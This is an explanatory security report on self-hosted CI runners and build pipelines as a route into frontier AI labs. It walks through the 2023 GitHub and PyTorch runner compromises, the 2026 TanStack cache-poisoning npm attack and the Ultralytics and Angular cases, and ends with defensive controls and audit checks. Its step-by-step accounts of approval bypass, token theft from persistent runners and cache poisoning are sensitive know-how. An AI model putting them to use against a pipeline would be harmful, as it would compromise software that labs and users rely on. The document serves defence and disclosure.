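# Self-hosted CI runners and build infrastructure as an attack path into frontier AI labs

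## Build servers, runners and the parts of a lab they touch

Continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) is the practice of building, testing and releasing software automatically whenever someone changes its code. The computers that carry out a CI/CD system's jobs are called runners. Code-hosting companies such as GitHub supply runners as a service, but a project or company can also attach its own machines, known as self-hosted runners.

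A runner executes whatever code it is sent, often while holding passwords and keys. An attacker who takes control of one may therefore reach other systems, which at a frontier lab could include the model. "Frontier lab" here means a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are clear examples, and Meta and the leading Chinese developers also qualify. The term excludes the open-source projects whose software these companies install, though an attacker can reach a lab through those projects too.

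### One change, from proposal to package

vLLM, an open-source program for running large language models, makes a good example because one of the people who run its CI has described nearly the whole path. Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, counts 1,918 changes merged in June 2026, about 64 a day.

Outsiders can't directly change a project's repository, which stores its code and the code's history. Instead, they copy the repository (the copy is called a fork), edit the copy, and ask the project to accept the edit by opening a fork pull request.

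Opening the pull request triggers a workflow, a file in the repository that lists jobs and the events that start them. In *Ambush from All Sides*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2024) divide each job into steps, which either run the project's own commands or call a script written by a third party. They counted about 2.26 million such calls, to 8,654 different scripts, across 324,672 GitHub repositories. A typical job therefore already includes third-party code before any contributor submits a change.

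vLLM runs light style and formatting checks immediately on GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI/CD service. The heavy tests run on a separate service, Buildkite, and start only once a committer, someone with the right to merge changes, thinks the proposal is ready. This is one of the few points on the path where a person makes a decision. A program then reads the change and picks the jobs. A documentation edit may start a handful, while a change to important GPU routines can start more than 100 of the suite's 266.

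Jobs wait in queues until a runner takes them. An early job builds a container image, a bundle of the program and everything it needs, and most of the later jobs run inside that image. Compiling is slow, so the builders keep a build cache of finished pieces that later jobs reuse. Every vLLM builder can read the compiler cache, but only builders working on the main branch, the project's official code, can write to it. Without that rule, a job testing an unreviewed proposal could put a malicious piece in the cache, and a later build of the official code would use it even if the proposal was never merged. GitHub's *Secure use reference* similarly warns that some workflow triggers run with high privileges and share the main branch's cache, so projects should not let them check out untrusted code.

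Many jobs also need secrets, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that open other systems. About a quarter of the pipelines that Pan and colleagues measured pass at least one. GitHub also issues every job its own token, which, according to the company's *Compromised runners*, works on a single repository and expires when the job ends. A workflow started from a fork pull request by the ordinary trigger gets read-only rights and no secrets, though other triggers give it more access. GitHub blanks out secrets in job logs but concedes that this is no real security boundary, since code that can read a secret can disguise it or send it elsewhere.

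Projects can avoid some stored secrets by using short-lived identity tokens, issued through OpenID Connect (OIDC). The CI/CD provider gives the job a signed statement of which repository it belongs to, and the receiving system checks the signature. *Introducing Cross-Repository CI Relay* describes how this works at PyTorch, the framework in which much of the field writes its models. Other projects test their software against proposed PyTorch changes and report back, and each report carries such a token. A workflow in one repository cannot obtain a token in another's name. However, the PyTorch engineers write that their relay "authenticates identity, not correctness". If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account at an approved project, the relay will accept false passing results from that project. Identity tokens have the same limit when a project uses them to publish software.

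Once the change is in the main branch, it waits for a release. Every second Monday, vLLM's release manager picks the recent commit (a saved state of the code) with the best test results, starts a release branch from it and adds selected fixes. Each candidate then has to pass the full test suite, a performance benchmark and an accuracy check on model answers. The project builds seven Python packages and eleven container images from the commit that passes, and briefly tests them.

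The remaining steps are much the same for most software. A job may sign the finished files with a private key, so that anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's owner approved exactly those bytes. It may also attach provenance, a signed record of where, from what source and by what process the files were built (SLSA, a standard covered later, defines levels of trust for such records). The job then uploads the files to a package registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, using a release credential. This is any token, key or identity that allows publication under the project's name. Under trusted publishing, the registry accepts a short-lived identity token from one named workflow instead of a stored password.

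Build output reaches users last. vLLM gets more than 5.6 million installs a month through pip, Python's standard installer, and an installed package runs with the rights of whoever installed it.

### Provider-hosted, persistent and ephemeral runners

How much damage a hostile job can do depends a good deal on the machine under it.

| | Provider-hosted | Persistent self-hosted | Ephemeral self-hosted |
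|---|---|---|---|
| Who maintains it | The CI/CD company | The project or lab | The project or lab |
| State when a job starts | Fresh virtual machine | Whatever earlier jobs left behind | Fresh, if the operator really rebuilds it |
| Hardware | What the provider offers | Anything the operator owns | Anything the operator can start on demand |
| Cost | Free allowance, then by the minute | Upkeep, busy or idle | Use while jobs run, plus start-up time |
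| Hostile code after the job | Disappears with the machine | Can stay and watch later jobs | Disappears, unless something outlives the machine |

GitHub describes its hosted runners as on-demand virtual machines that it secures and updates itself. It doesn't charge for self-hosted runners, but the owner pays for the machines. GitHub notes in *Self-hosted runners* that these don't need a clean instance for each job. This is convenient, but untrusted code from one job can remain on a persistent machine when the next job arrives with its secrets. The risk can extend across projects, since GitHub may send jobs from several repositories to a runner that an organisation has registered centrally. Operators can sort runners into groups to contain this.

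Ephemeral runners, which their operators destroy after a single job, remove most of the persistence. GitHub warns that automatic destruction may be less effective than intended, because nothing guarantees that a runner took only one job before it was destroyed. GitHub's just-in-time runners do enforce a one-job limit, but reusing their hardware can still expose information from the environment. A lab's claim to use ephemeral runners is therefore hard to judge without knowing whether it destroys the runner program, the container, the virtual machine or the disk.

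vLLM shows how mixed a real fleet can be. Its rented machines take one job each and shut down. On Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines under common management), each job gets a new container, though the computer underneath carries on. A few standalone machines, among them a server with eight A100 graphics processors, simply take job after job.

GitHub does not support its hosted runners on Enterprise Server, the edition that a company installs on its own computers. A lab that keeps its code on Enterprise Server therefore has to host its own runners, and the caution about persistent machines applies to it.

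### Why machine-learning projects run their own

Hardware is the most obvious reason to self-host runners. AI software has to work on many kinds of graphics processors (GPUs) and other accelerators, and a change that works on one may fail to compile on another or change a model's answers without causing an error. vLLM's 58 runner queues cover chips from several makers. Outside AI, Pan and colleagues found that the Linux kernel was the only one of GitHub's ten top-ranked repositories without a CI/CD pipeline, which they attributed to tests that need particular hardware.

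vLLM's CI ran 13 million job minutes in June 2026, an average of about 300 jobs running at any time. The peak was 1,400 runners at once. The full CI result for one change takes an hour or two on average, and Luu mentions a bad period when jobs took ten hours.

The project could not afford all this itself, and partner organisations donate a fleet worth millions of dollars a year. PyTorch also relies on outside support. Its CI pipeline moved to the Linux Foundation in September 2024, according to PyTorch's *Working Groups*, and PyTorch (2026) credits Meta, AWS, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA with contributing hardware, engineering effort and expertise. Companies can sponsor the infrastructure at levels of $250,000, $500,000 and $1 million or more, in cloud credits or cash.

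Operators also have reason to share expensive hardware among jobs. vLLM splits one H200 processor into seven isolated slices so that seven jobs can use it at once, and keeps large models on shared storage so that jobs don't have to download them each time. This sharing is sensible, and some of it helps even on ephemeral machines, but both the processor and the storage remain in use after a single job ends. A security reviewer would want to know whether jobs can write to that storage or only read it.

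### Software the labs did not write

The public evidence on what labs use is strongest for OpenAI. In January 2020 it announced that it was standardising on PyTorch, a framework developed at Facebook, now Meta. OpenAI (2020) said it made the change to speed up research, and that the time to try out an idea in generative modelling had fallen from weeks to days. The dependence seems to have lasted, since a 2026 OpenAI job advertisement, *Research Infrastructure Engineer, Training Systems*, lists PyTorch among the things the engineer will debug. PyTorch's project leads name Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple among the companies PyTorch supports. They have an interest in promoting the project, but OpenAI's documents support the claim about OpenAI.

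Other tools also depend on PyTorch, including vLLM, its rival SGLang and Hugging Face's Transformers library. The PyTorch Foundation now hosts vLLM, along with DeepSpeed and Ray, which spread AI work across many machines. Mark Collier, the foundation's executive director, told The Stack that nobody wants to ship a new GPU accelerator without support in PyTorch and vLLM (*There's growing pressure on the PyTorch Foundation*).

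A lab's security team can lock down every build machine the company owns and still depend on a release process that a foundation, its sponsors and many volunteers run elsewhere.

### Three ways into a lab

**Outside code runs on a machine that the lab or its project operates.** This is the most direct way in, because test machines exist to run proposed code. vLLM's partners install a small Buildkite program that connects outwards to fetch work, so they need not open their networks to incoming connections or give the vLLM team access. The job still runs inside the partner's environment, though, with whatever network access the machine has. GitHub tells operators to check which keys are on a runner and which sensitive services it can reach. Private repositories are also at risk. GitHub warns that anyone who can fork the code and open a pull request, generally everyone with read access, can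 compromise a self-hosted runner. In a lab, this could include a contractor or someone who has taken over an employee's account.

**Someone installs a tampered package inside the lab.** An attacker can alter a package upstream, without touching the lab's build system, and the lab's machines then fetch it in the normal course of work. Something similar but harmless happened to vLLM. Its tests would pass on a Monday and crash on the Wednesday, though nothing in the project's own code explained the failure. The build had picked up a new version of FlashInfer, an outside library. vLLM now pins the exact version of every package its CI uses, including indirect dependencies. A malicious release would have reached the build the same way, and might not have caused a crash to reveal it.

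**A stolen credential can expose the lab's repositories.** Some tokens give access to far more than the CI job needs. GitHub advises never putting a classic personal access token in a workflow, because it can access every repository its owner can access in their organisations. SecurityWeek reported in *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain Compromise* that researchers who got onto PyTorch's self-hosted runners in 2023 found tokens with access to more than 93 repositories, many of them private. An attacker with such a token can leave the build machine and use the code host's ordinary interface, where the traffic may look like a colleague's.

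### What is at stake

Training code, the programs and settings that turn data into a model, is normally kept in repositories, so anyone with a credential that can read them can copy the code and the research in it. Altering the code may be worse, since a small change could affect a model without causing a crash.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab. The models in vLLM's shared storage come from Hugging Face, a public site, so stealing them would gain an attacker little. A lab that used the same layout to test its serving software on an unreleased model would give every test job access to that model's weights.

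An evaluation harness is the software that runs tests on a model and scores the results. Accurate scores matter more here than secrecy. vLLM's harness poses mathematics and reasoning questions, stores the answers and feeds one of the three gates a release must pass, so anyone who could alter the scoring could get a faulty release through. Labs also use evaluations to decide whether a model is safe to release, and a tampered harness would corrupt the evidence for that decision.

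Signing keys are much smaller than model weights and much easier to exfiltrate. An attacker who has copied a key can sign files on any computer, and those files will pass users' signature checks until the owner revokes the key and the users' software receives the revocation.

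## Running outside contributors' code on your own machines

A project that tests outsiders' proposed code changes on its own hardware has to decide who may start a job and what that job can access on the machine and its network. In 2023, security researchers Adnan Khan and John Stawinski showed how much access an outsider could gain when a project left both decisions to default settings. Khan tested the attack on GitHub itself in July, and the two reported the same weakness in PyTorch a few weeks later.

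### What one accepted change allowed

Since April 2021, GitHub has held a first-time contributor's workflows until a project maintainer approves them. GitHub (2021) added more approval settings that July. The default, though, covered only people who had never had a change merged, so after one merged correction, however trivial, a contributor's jobs ran without prior approval.

This rule is tolerable on a hosted runner, where a troublemaker can do little except waste computing time. GitHub now says on its page about limiting Actions for an organisation that the approval settings exist to prevent such waste, and warns that on a self-hosted runner the same exemption lets potentially malicious code execute automatically on the owner's infrastructure.

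Two other defaults increased the risk. When a fork pull request triggers the ordinary tests, GitHub uses the proposer's edited version of the workflow file, and Khan points out in *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* that those edits can change which machine runs the job. An outsider's job could therefore run on a project's own runners even if the project reserved them for nightly builds. A runner installed by the standard steps also persists from one job to the next.

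### GitHub's own runner images

GitHub's hosted runners start from disk images whose source code is in a public repository. Between February and July 2023, that repository used persistent self-hosted runners and the default approval setting. Khan got a one-character correction merged on July 20 and had code running on GitHub's build machines the next day. The code stayed on one of them for five days. GitHub had not detected it when Khan's report arrived on July 22. GitHub began making changes on July 25 and paid a $20,000 bounty in November.

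Khan could reach a job token with full write access, which would have allowed changes to the image source code. The build jobs also exposed administrator credentials for the server that managed GitHub's private cloud of Macs, and Azure credentials for a storage account that held builds.

Khan stopped there and did not log in to the Mac server or alter an image. Khan thinks a small change would probably have passed unnoticed into the weekly image release, and from there into the builds of every customer using hosted runners, but concedes that only GitHub knows what other checks were in place. Khan therefore demonstrated the credential theft but only inferred, plausibly, that it could have led to the compromise of GitHub's customers.

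### The PyTorch disclosure

Khan then worked with Stawinski, a colleague at the security company Praetorian, to look for the same weakness elsewhere, and PyTorch was one of their first targets. The project had more than 70 workflows and several persistent runners, and its public history showed that past contributors could start jobs without approval. The pair corrected a typo in a documentation file, and a maintainer merged the change. Their next pull request gave them access to three of PyTorch's own machines, two running Linux and one running Windows.

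That pull request had no access to secrets, under GitHub's rules for forks. But the machines were persistent, so the researchers could wait for one of the project's official jobs to run there with a token that could write to the repository. Each token expired when its job ended, but PyTorch ran so many jobs that another token would soon be available.

The job token taken from the self-hosted runner could also start other workflows, including a weekly job that used personal access tokens belonging to two of PyTorch's bot accounts. PyTorch ran that job only on GitHub's hosted machines, which kept the bot accounts' tokens off its own runners, but it still lost them because the job token could start the weekly job with altered code. A read-only job token would have prevented this. Read-only tokens are now GitHub's default for newly created organisations, although anyone with write access to a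 repository can raise a job's permissions by editing its workflow file.

The two bot tokens opened the 93-odd repositories mentioned earlier, with administrative rights over several, SecurityWeek reported. The researchers also took a set of AWS keys that could upload PyTorch releases to cloud storage. Between them, these credentials would have allowed an attacker to:

- replace or add files on PyTorch's GitHub release page
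- upload altered releases to the project's AWS storage
- alter other projects in the PyTorch organisation, which fewer people watch
- probably add code to PyTorch's main branch, since one bot account could propose a change and the other approve it.

The researchers did not try the last of these, and they did not know who downloaded the releases held on AWS. To prove they had access, they put Stawinski's name in the title of an existing release. PyTorch required a second account to approve each change, but the same job could access both accounts' tokens.

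Stawinski and Khan reported this to Meta, whose bounty programme covered PyTorch, on August 9, 2023. Meta told them in October that it considered the issue mitigated. They disagreed, and after more correspondence Meta paid them $5,000 in December, plus 10% for the delay. Another researcher, Marcus Young, had run code on a PyTorch runner earlier in 2023 and received $10,000. That had warned PyTorch's maintainers, but whatever they did in response left the approval setting and the persistent machines in place.

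The researchers recommended isolated, ephemeral runners and approval for every outside contributor. PyTorch first responded with layered controls but no approval requirement, a choice Stawinski considered questionable. The project's written policy later required approval.

### How many projects were exposed

Khan and Stawinski identified thousands of other GitHub repositories prone to the same attack, according to SecurityWeek. Praetorian, describing a talk on the campaign, cites dozens of reports and more than $250,000 in bounties. The bounties came only from repositories that the researchers tested and whose owners pay for reports, a much smaller number than the thousands that looked vulnerable.

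There seems to be no public count from 2025 or 2026, and a good one would be hard to make because only the organisation itself can see all the relevant settings. Legit Security, a software security company, scanned more than three million public repositories by reading the type of runner named in each workflow file. That method misses some of the danger because, as BoostSecurity, which makes a scanner for build systems, notes, an organisation is exposed as soon as its settings let public repositories use self-hosted runners, even if no workflow file mentions one. The method also exaggerates the danger by counting projects that require approval and use clean machines.

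### GitHub's rules in 2026

The default has not changed. First-time contributors need approval, and anyone with a merged change does not. A project can choose among three policies:

1. Approval only for contributors who are new to GitHub itself and have never had a change merged into the project.
2. Approval for anyone who has never had a change merged into the project (the default).
3. Approval for every external contributor, meaning anyone who is neither a member or owner of the repository nor a member of the organisation.

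GitHub now warns, next to the first two options, that a malicious user could qualify for exemption from approval by fixing a typo. It is odd that the company has kept the default for three years after paying $20,000 to learn of this problem. Willison (2024), a software developer who commented on the PyTorch case, suggested making it more obvious to maintainers when an approval grants a contributor future rights, but changing the default would be simpler.

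GitHub advises in its security guidance that self-hosted runners should "almost never be used for public repositories". It adds that a project can require a reviewer's approval before a job receives certain secrets, but an intruder already on a self-hosted runner may still get them because the job is not isolated.

In June 2026, GitHub put workflow execution protections into public preview. These let administrators define who may trigger workflows and which events may start them. GitHub checks the rules before a run begins, so an attacker can't remove them by editing the workflow file. In July, it began automatically holding suspicious runs in public repositories until a collaborator with write access approves them in an authenticated web session.

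The second of these is a useful backstop, but nobody should rely on it. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) notes that GitHub has disclosed neither the signals the feature uses nor its expected false-alarm rate, and that the feature is not available on Enterprise Server. GitHub designed it to catch attackers who use stolen credentials to push malicious workflows. It is unclear whether it would also catch an attacker who first contributes a legitimate typo fix and attacks later.

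### Choosing the controls

**Keeping self-hosted runners away from public repositories** removes the problem entirely and has few drawbacks for most software. It is also the right default for a frontier lab, whose build machines may sit near unreleased models. An organisation can stop its repositories from registering their own runners, but workflows can still reach runners registered for the organisation or the enterprise, so the operator also has to restrict the runner groups. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Runner Group Should Be Limited to Private Repositories* rates a group that public repositories can use as a high-severity finding, because a hostile pull request could give an attacker a path from the runner into the private network.

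**Requiring approval for every outside contributor** would have stopped both 2023 intrusions as the researchers carried them out, and it takes one change of setting. If a public project does only one thing on this list, it should be this. The protection depends on a person reading the change, though, and reviewers get tired. Khan accepts that an attacker could still hide something in a large, legitimate-looking proposal, though with a much lower chance of success. TechRepublic suggests that reviewers check who started the run, what changed in the workflow files, what permissions it requests and whether it downloads unfamiliar code.

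Some projects start their resource-intensive tests when a maintainer comments on a pull request, which can bypass the approval setting. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, warns that the proposer may change the code between the comment and the run. The remedy is for the maintainer to approve one commit by its hash and for the job to fetch only that commit.

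In both cases the researchers gained their most useful credentials by waiting on a machine for somebody else's job. Ephemeral runners prevent this if the operator really destroys the machine after each job. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, gives each job a single-use virtual machine. Charmhub's *How to comply with security requirements* also describes an optional check that makes Canonical's runners refuse jobs from any repository whose settings break the policy. The check is better than a written rule because a repository owner who loosens a setting loses the use of the runners.

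An outsider's code can still do harm on an ephemeral runner, because it has the machine's network access and identity until its job ends. Khan writes that the campaign also succeeded against some ephemeral runners, including ones managed by Actions Runner Controller, a common tool for starting runners on Kubernetes.

**Runners should be cut off from the internal network.** On GitHub's Mac build machine, Khan could reach the sign-in page of the server whose administrator password was in the build job. A network rule blocking that connection would have made the password much less useful to an intruder. But the legitimate build needed the connection, which is a reason to run untrusted jobs on a separate network without it.

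Filtering outgoing traffic gives only partial protection. A runner has to contact GitHub to receive work, and the researchers kept their access to PyTorch's machines through GitHub's own runner software. A firewall that allowed all traffic to GitHub would not have stopped them, though it would stop simpler thefts that send secrets to an unfamiliar server. The filter needs to run outside the machine, where an intruder with administrator rights can't switch it off. GitHub is building a filter like this, according to its 2026 security roadmap, but only for the runners it hosts, so operators of self-hosted runners have to supply their own.

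**Machines that run outside code should have no standing cloud identity.** Cloud providers can attach a role to a rented machine, and any program on that machine can then get the role's credentials from the metadata service at a local address. This is convenient on a trusted server but dangerous on one that runs strangers' code. The safe arrangement is to give the machine no role, or one that can only read public test data, and have the few jobs that need more access obtain their own short-lived identity tokens.

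These controls fail in different ways, so it makes sense to use several. If a reviewer misses something and approves the run, the outsider's code executes, and how much damage it can do depends on the other four controls.

### What this costs a project that needs GPUs

The first option is hardest for AI projects because of the hardware their tests need. In a draft design for Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling data-processing jobs, a first job checks whether a run is trusted. Trusted runs go to single-use containers on Airflow's own AWS machines, and all others go to GitHub's hosted runners. The list of trusted people is kept in a separate infrastructure repository, so contributors can't add a name to it in their pull requests. But this only works if the hosted runners can run the tests, and a change to a GPU routine has to be tested on a suitable GPU before it's merged, whoever wrote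 it.

Approval takes more of reviewers' time as the number of outside contributors grows. Ephemeral machines add start-up time and lose their caches. Tenki, a company that sells runners, notes that the warm caches on a persistent machine can speed up later jobs. A clean machine has to fetch everything again, including any models the tests load.

Resets waste a larger share of processor time on short jobs. If a reset takes five minutes, the processor is idle for a third of the time with a ten-minute test and 4% of the time with a two-hour test. An operator could reasonably use full resets for long jobs and another arrangement for short ones, such as grouping several tests from the same approved commit into one job.

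A cloud provider can replace an ordinary virtual machine in minutes, but an operator can't discard scarce hardware after each job. PyTorch's engineers, for example, refer to "the single B200 we own," an Nvidia GPU on their cluster. The operator can at best rebuild the software around it between jobs.

### How PyTorch runs its machines now

PyTorch's maintainers described their compromise in a commit titled *Document CI/CD security philosophy*, whose text shipped in version 2.6's *Security Policy*. Pull requests from non-members need approval before their workflows run. To limit the number of approvals, the project readily gives regular contributors write access to the repository.

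This still requires PyTorch to trust the people it exempts from approval. GitHub warns that anyone with write access can read every secret configured in a repository, so those people could read any secrets stored there. PyTorch therefore doesn't rely on repository secrets. It also allows only administrators and a bot that checks reviews against written rules to merge code.

Some test runners remain persistent for efficiency. The policy states that jobs from unrelated pull requests may run one after another on the same machine and that an intruder could exploit this. Release builds, uploads and merges must use ephemeral machines, so the 2023 technique of waiting on a persistent runner for a later job should no longer lead to a release credential. The remaining risk is that one contributor's tests could compromise another's. That seems acceptable for an open-source project whose code is already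 public, but a lab with unreleased models should not copy the arrangement.

PyTorch's self-hosted runners, which operate from the PyTorch Foundation's own cloud accounts, have also been moving from rented AWS virtual machines to containers on a Kubernetes cluster. *Migrating a workflow from EC2 to OSDC*, an undated PyTorch playbook, explains how to move jobs across. Containers are easier to replace, but they normally share an operating-system kernel with other containers on the same machine, so they isolate jobs less strongly than virtual machines do. The new jobs also receive an AWS role during setup, so a reviewer would need to know what that role permits.

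The PyTorch Foundation's *PyTorch Multi-Cloud CI Working Group* wants any interested organisation to be able to contribute machines on any cloud, and has drafted guidelines for securing and monitoring them. More donors should make testing cheaper and broader, but each one adds an operator who has to apply the guidelines.

### Checking that the controls are in force

An assessor who can see both the settings and a sample of recent runs can fairly easily check most of a lab's claim that it uses ephemeral runners and requires approval.

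| Control | Settings to read | Signs that it is not working |
|---|---|---|
| No self-hosted runners on public repositories | Runner groups at organisation and enterprise level; permission to register runners in a repository | A public run log that names a self-hosted machine |
| Approval for all outsiders | Fork approval policy of the organisation and of every repository | An outsider with one merged change whose later jobs started at once |
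| Ephemeral runners | Registration method; records of machines created and destroyed | The same runner name on many jobs; a log message about cleaning up an earlier copy of the code |
| Network isolation | Firewall rules held outside the runner | A harmless test job that can reach an internal service |
| No standing cloud identity | Role attached to the machine or container | Cloud logs showing use of that role by a job that had no need of it |

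An assessor needs to check the approval policy for each repository, because a repository's own setting overrides the organisation's. A script can collect the policies through GitHub's API. The run history is a useful second check. Stawinski and Khan worked out PyTorch's setting from outside by looking at how earlier contributors' pull requests had behaved.

Both log signs of persistence come from Khan, who considers the clean-up message nearly always accurate. Finding neither sign is weaker evidence against persistence, because an operator can give each runner a random name and still reuse its disk. The assessor should therefore compare a few job times with the cloud provider's records of when machines started and stopped.

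Most of a frontier lab's repositories are private, and private repositories have different fork settings. An organisation can let workflows from forks run with read-only rights and no secrets, or it can also give them write tokens or every secret. An assessor should expect the write-token and secrets options to be off. A separate option requires approval for collaborators who lack write permission. None of these settings restrains employees with write access, who can start workflows by default. Execution protections, now in preview, can narrow that access. Their evaluation mode records what a rule would have blocked without enforcing it, so a lab that shows only evaluation results has not yet turned the control on.

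In both 2023 cases the researchers used a stolen token to delete the logs of their own pull requests, so a GitHub history with no sign of an attack is poor evidence that none happened. The lab should copy its run records, as they are written, to storage that no build job can alter.

Copies also matter for older events, because GitHub keeps logs for 90 days by default and public repositories can't extend that. Run records used to last at least 400 days whatever the retention setting, but since October 1, 2026 they have followed that setting too (Private DevOps, 2026). GitHub's runner-images repository was exposed for about five months, and GitHub's default records today would not cover all of an exposure that long.

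## Separating untrusted jobs from release jobs

A project that carefully approves outsiders' jobs and destroys every machine afterwards can still lose control of its releases, because jobs share more than machines. A test job may save files that the release job later loads, or expose the token of a bot account that another repository trusts. Securing a release therefore requires finding and removing every connection between the jobs an outsider can influence and the job that publishes.

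### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. At 19:20 UTC on May 11, 2026, an attacker began uploading 84 malicious releases to npm, two for each of 42 TanStack packages. The uploads took about six minutes. TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026), which Tanner Linsley wrote the same day, traces the attack to three weaknesses that the attacker used in turn. The registry accepted the packages because they arrived with a genuine short-lived identity token from TanStack's own release workflow. The attacker did not steal an npm token or change the workflow. The packages also passed SLSA provenance checks, according to Strobes Security's *The TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack That Hit 170 Packages* (2026).

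Installing one of the packages also ran a program that searched the machine for cloud credentials, GitHub and npm tokens, and SSH keys. The program then tried to republish any other packages the victim maintained, with the same malware inside. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) shows that the attack affected at least one frontier lab.

The attack began with a fork pull request at about 10:49 that morning. TanStack's ordinary test workflow never ran on it because GitHub held the workflow for an approval that no maintainer gave. Two other workflows started at once because the approval rule for newcomers doesn't cover their trigger, `pull_request_target`, which runs a workflow in the project's own context instead of the fork's. One added labels, which is a safe use of the trigger. The other fetched and built the outsider's code to measure how the change affected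 the size of the finished package.

That workflow was designed to limit part of the danger. The job that built the outsider's code had read-only permissions, and a separate job posted the results. But the read-only setting applies to the ordinary job token, and GitHub's cache uses a different, internal token, so the build job could still save files to the cache. Because it ran in the project's own context, it saved them where the main branch's jobs would look. By 11:31 the attacker had emptied and closed the pull request, but the files stayed in the cache.

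Nothing visible happened for nearly eight hours. At 19:15 a maintainer merged someone else's legitimate fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the cached files, as designed, and malicious code among them took the identity token from the runner's memory. A second merge a minute later started another run with the same result.

Both runs failed their tests, so TanStack's own publishing step never ran, but the malware could use the token to send packages to npm directly. Requiring tests to pass before release blocked only that step. Any code running in the workflow could still obtain permission to publish.

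| Weakness | Missing boundary | What TanStack did |
|---|---|---|
| A privileged workflow built code from a fork | Between an outsider's code and the project's own context | Restructured the workflow that day; later removed the trigger from its CI |
| Test and release jobs shared a build cache | Between files an outsider could write and files the release job loaded | Emptied the caches of all its repositories that day; later switched caching off |
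| Any code in the release workflow could obtain a publishing token | Between building a package and having the right to publish it | Proposed manual review of releases, or a check on which workflow step had published |

TanStack considers all three vulnerabilities necessary to the attack. All three belong to known classes, according to an advisory on GitHub (2026). Khan described the second, cache poisoning, in 2024. In March 2025, attackers who compromised a popular third-party script for GitHub workflows took tokens from runner memory in the same way. TanStack admits that it had never audited its `pull_request_target` workflows, although people had known for years that the trigger was dangerous.

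### How TanStack found out and what it changed

TanStack had no alert for unexpected releases and learned of the attack from outsiders. Its estimate of about 20 minutes to detection is slightly low, since its own timeline puts the first public report at about 19:50, 24 minutes after the last batch of uploads and half an hour after the first. Its summary credits the discovery to a researcher working for StepSecurity, a company that protects build pipelines, but its timeline credits someone using the name carlini, who listed 14 of the 42 packages.

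The project's maintainers think they were lucky, because the malware broke the tests and the failed runs made the attack easier to notice. A more careful attacker might have gone on publishing for hours.

In its first-day account, TanStack said it had not yet checked the logs to confirm that the size-measuring workflow wrote to the cache, and did not know how many people had downloaded the packages. The timing of the cache entry, the merges and the uploads supports the overall sequence, so the main conclusions are probably correct. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) shows that the US government added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on May 27, with a deadline of June 10 for action.

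On the day of the attack, besides the changes in the table, TanStack pinned outside scripts to fixed commit hashes and added conditions that stop some jobs from running outside the official repositories. Masiero reports in *After cyberattacks* that the project then stopped accepting text messages as a second login factor. It also planned to let only core maintainers change workflow files, to make the zizmor scanner a required check on every pull request, and to replace its old caching setup with a function that restores files and has more cautious defaults.

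TanStack replaced the dangerous trigger with `workflow_run`, which starts one workflow when another has finished. GitHub recommends this split because the first workflow can handle the outsider's code without privileges. The second workflow has privileges, so the split is safe only if it treats everything it receives from the first as data. If it executes a file that the first one produced, the outsider's code runs with the project's rights.

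TanStack also considered accepting pull requests by invitation only, but was reluctant because many maintainers start out as users who propose a small change. Masiero reports that TanStack thinks the rule would not have prevented the May attack. This is hard to follow, since the attack started with an outsider's pull request. The better argument against the rule is that the project can keep outside contributions if it fixes the boundaries in the table.

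### Ultralytics in 2024

Machine-learning developers had a similar warning 17 months earlier. On December 4, 2024, a malicious version of Ultralytics' widely used computer-vision library, which then had almost 60 million downloads, appeared on PyPI and installed a cryptocurrency miner on users' machines. According to Schneier on Security's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024), the attacker got into the build environment through a GitHub Actions weakness that someone had already reported.

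According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the first version stayed up for about 12 hours. Another malicious version appeared three and a half hours after that one was removed and stayed up for an hour. Two more followed on December 7, the first of which stayed up for about eight hours.

PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains why the Ultralytics attack came in two rounds. In the first, the attacker tampered with the GitHub Actions cache that the build used, so the project's real release workflow built and uploaded the malware. In the second, the attacker used an old, unrevoked PyPI token that the workflow could still read, probably left over from before the project adopted trusted publishing.

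Ultralytics suggested that the attackers had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing, but PyPI rejected this claim (Gooding, 2024, *PyPI on Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack*). The signing had worked, but it recorded the output of a build that an outsider had already influenced.

PyPI advised publishers that month to avoid both `pull_request_target` and shared caches during build and release. That public warning, based on a real attack, covered two of TanStack's three weaknesses well over a year before May 2026. The advice applied to JavaScript projects too because the weaknesses were in GitHub Actions, though JavaScript developers may not read advice from a Python registry.

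A cryptocurrency miner is also a fairly mild payload, since it uses electricity and is easy to notice. The same access would have let the attacker install something like the TanStack credential stealer on machines that train and test models.

### Trust shared between repositories

In TanStack's case, the outsider's job and the release job were in one repository. Khan showed in December 2025 that the two jobs can also be connected across repositories, as described in *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular*. The developers of Angular, Google's framework for building web applications, keep shared tools in a second repository. On December 10, someone added a small workflow there to test how GitHub reports details such as branch names.

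The workflow inserted the branch name of an incoming pull request into a command, so an outsider could choose a name that ran as code. This is a well-known mistake, but the workflow had a read-only token and used no secrets. Khan writes that until 2024 most developers, Khan included, thought this combination was safe.

But the workflow shared a cache with a scheduled job that updates Angular's dependencies, and that job held a token for a bot account called angular-robot. Khan altered the cache and had the token the next day.

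The token let the bot change labels in the main Angular repository, but not code. The bot could also edit pull requests that it had opened from its own copies of the code. Angular cancelled existing approvals whenever a pull request changed, but it exempted certain bots, including this one. An attacker could therefore have altered one of the bot's pull requests after the maintainers approved it. Khan argued that this could have led to a private key with administrative rights over Angular.

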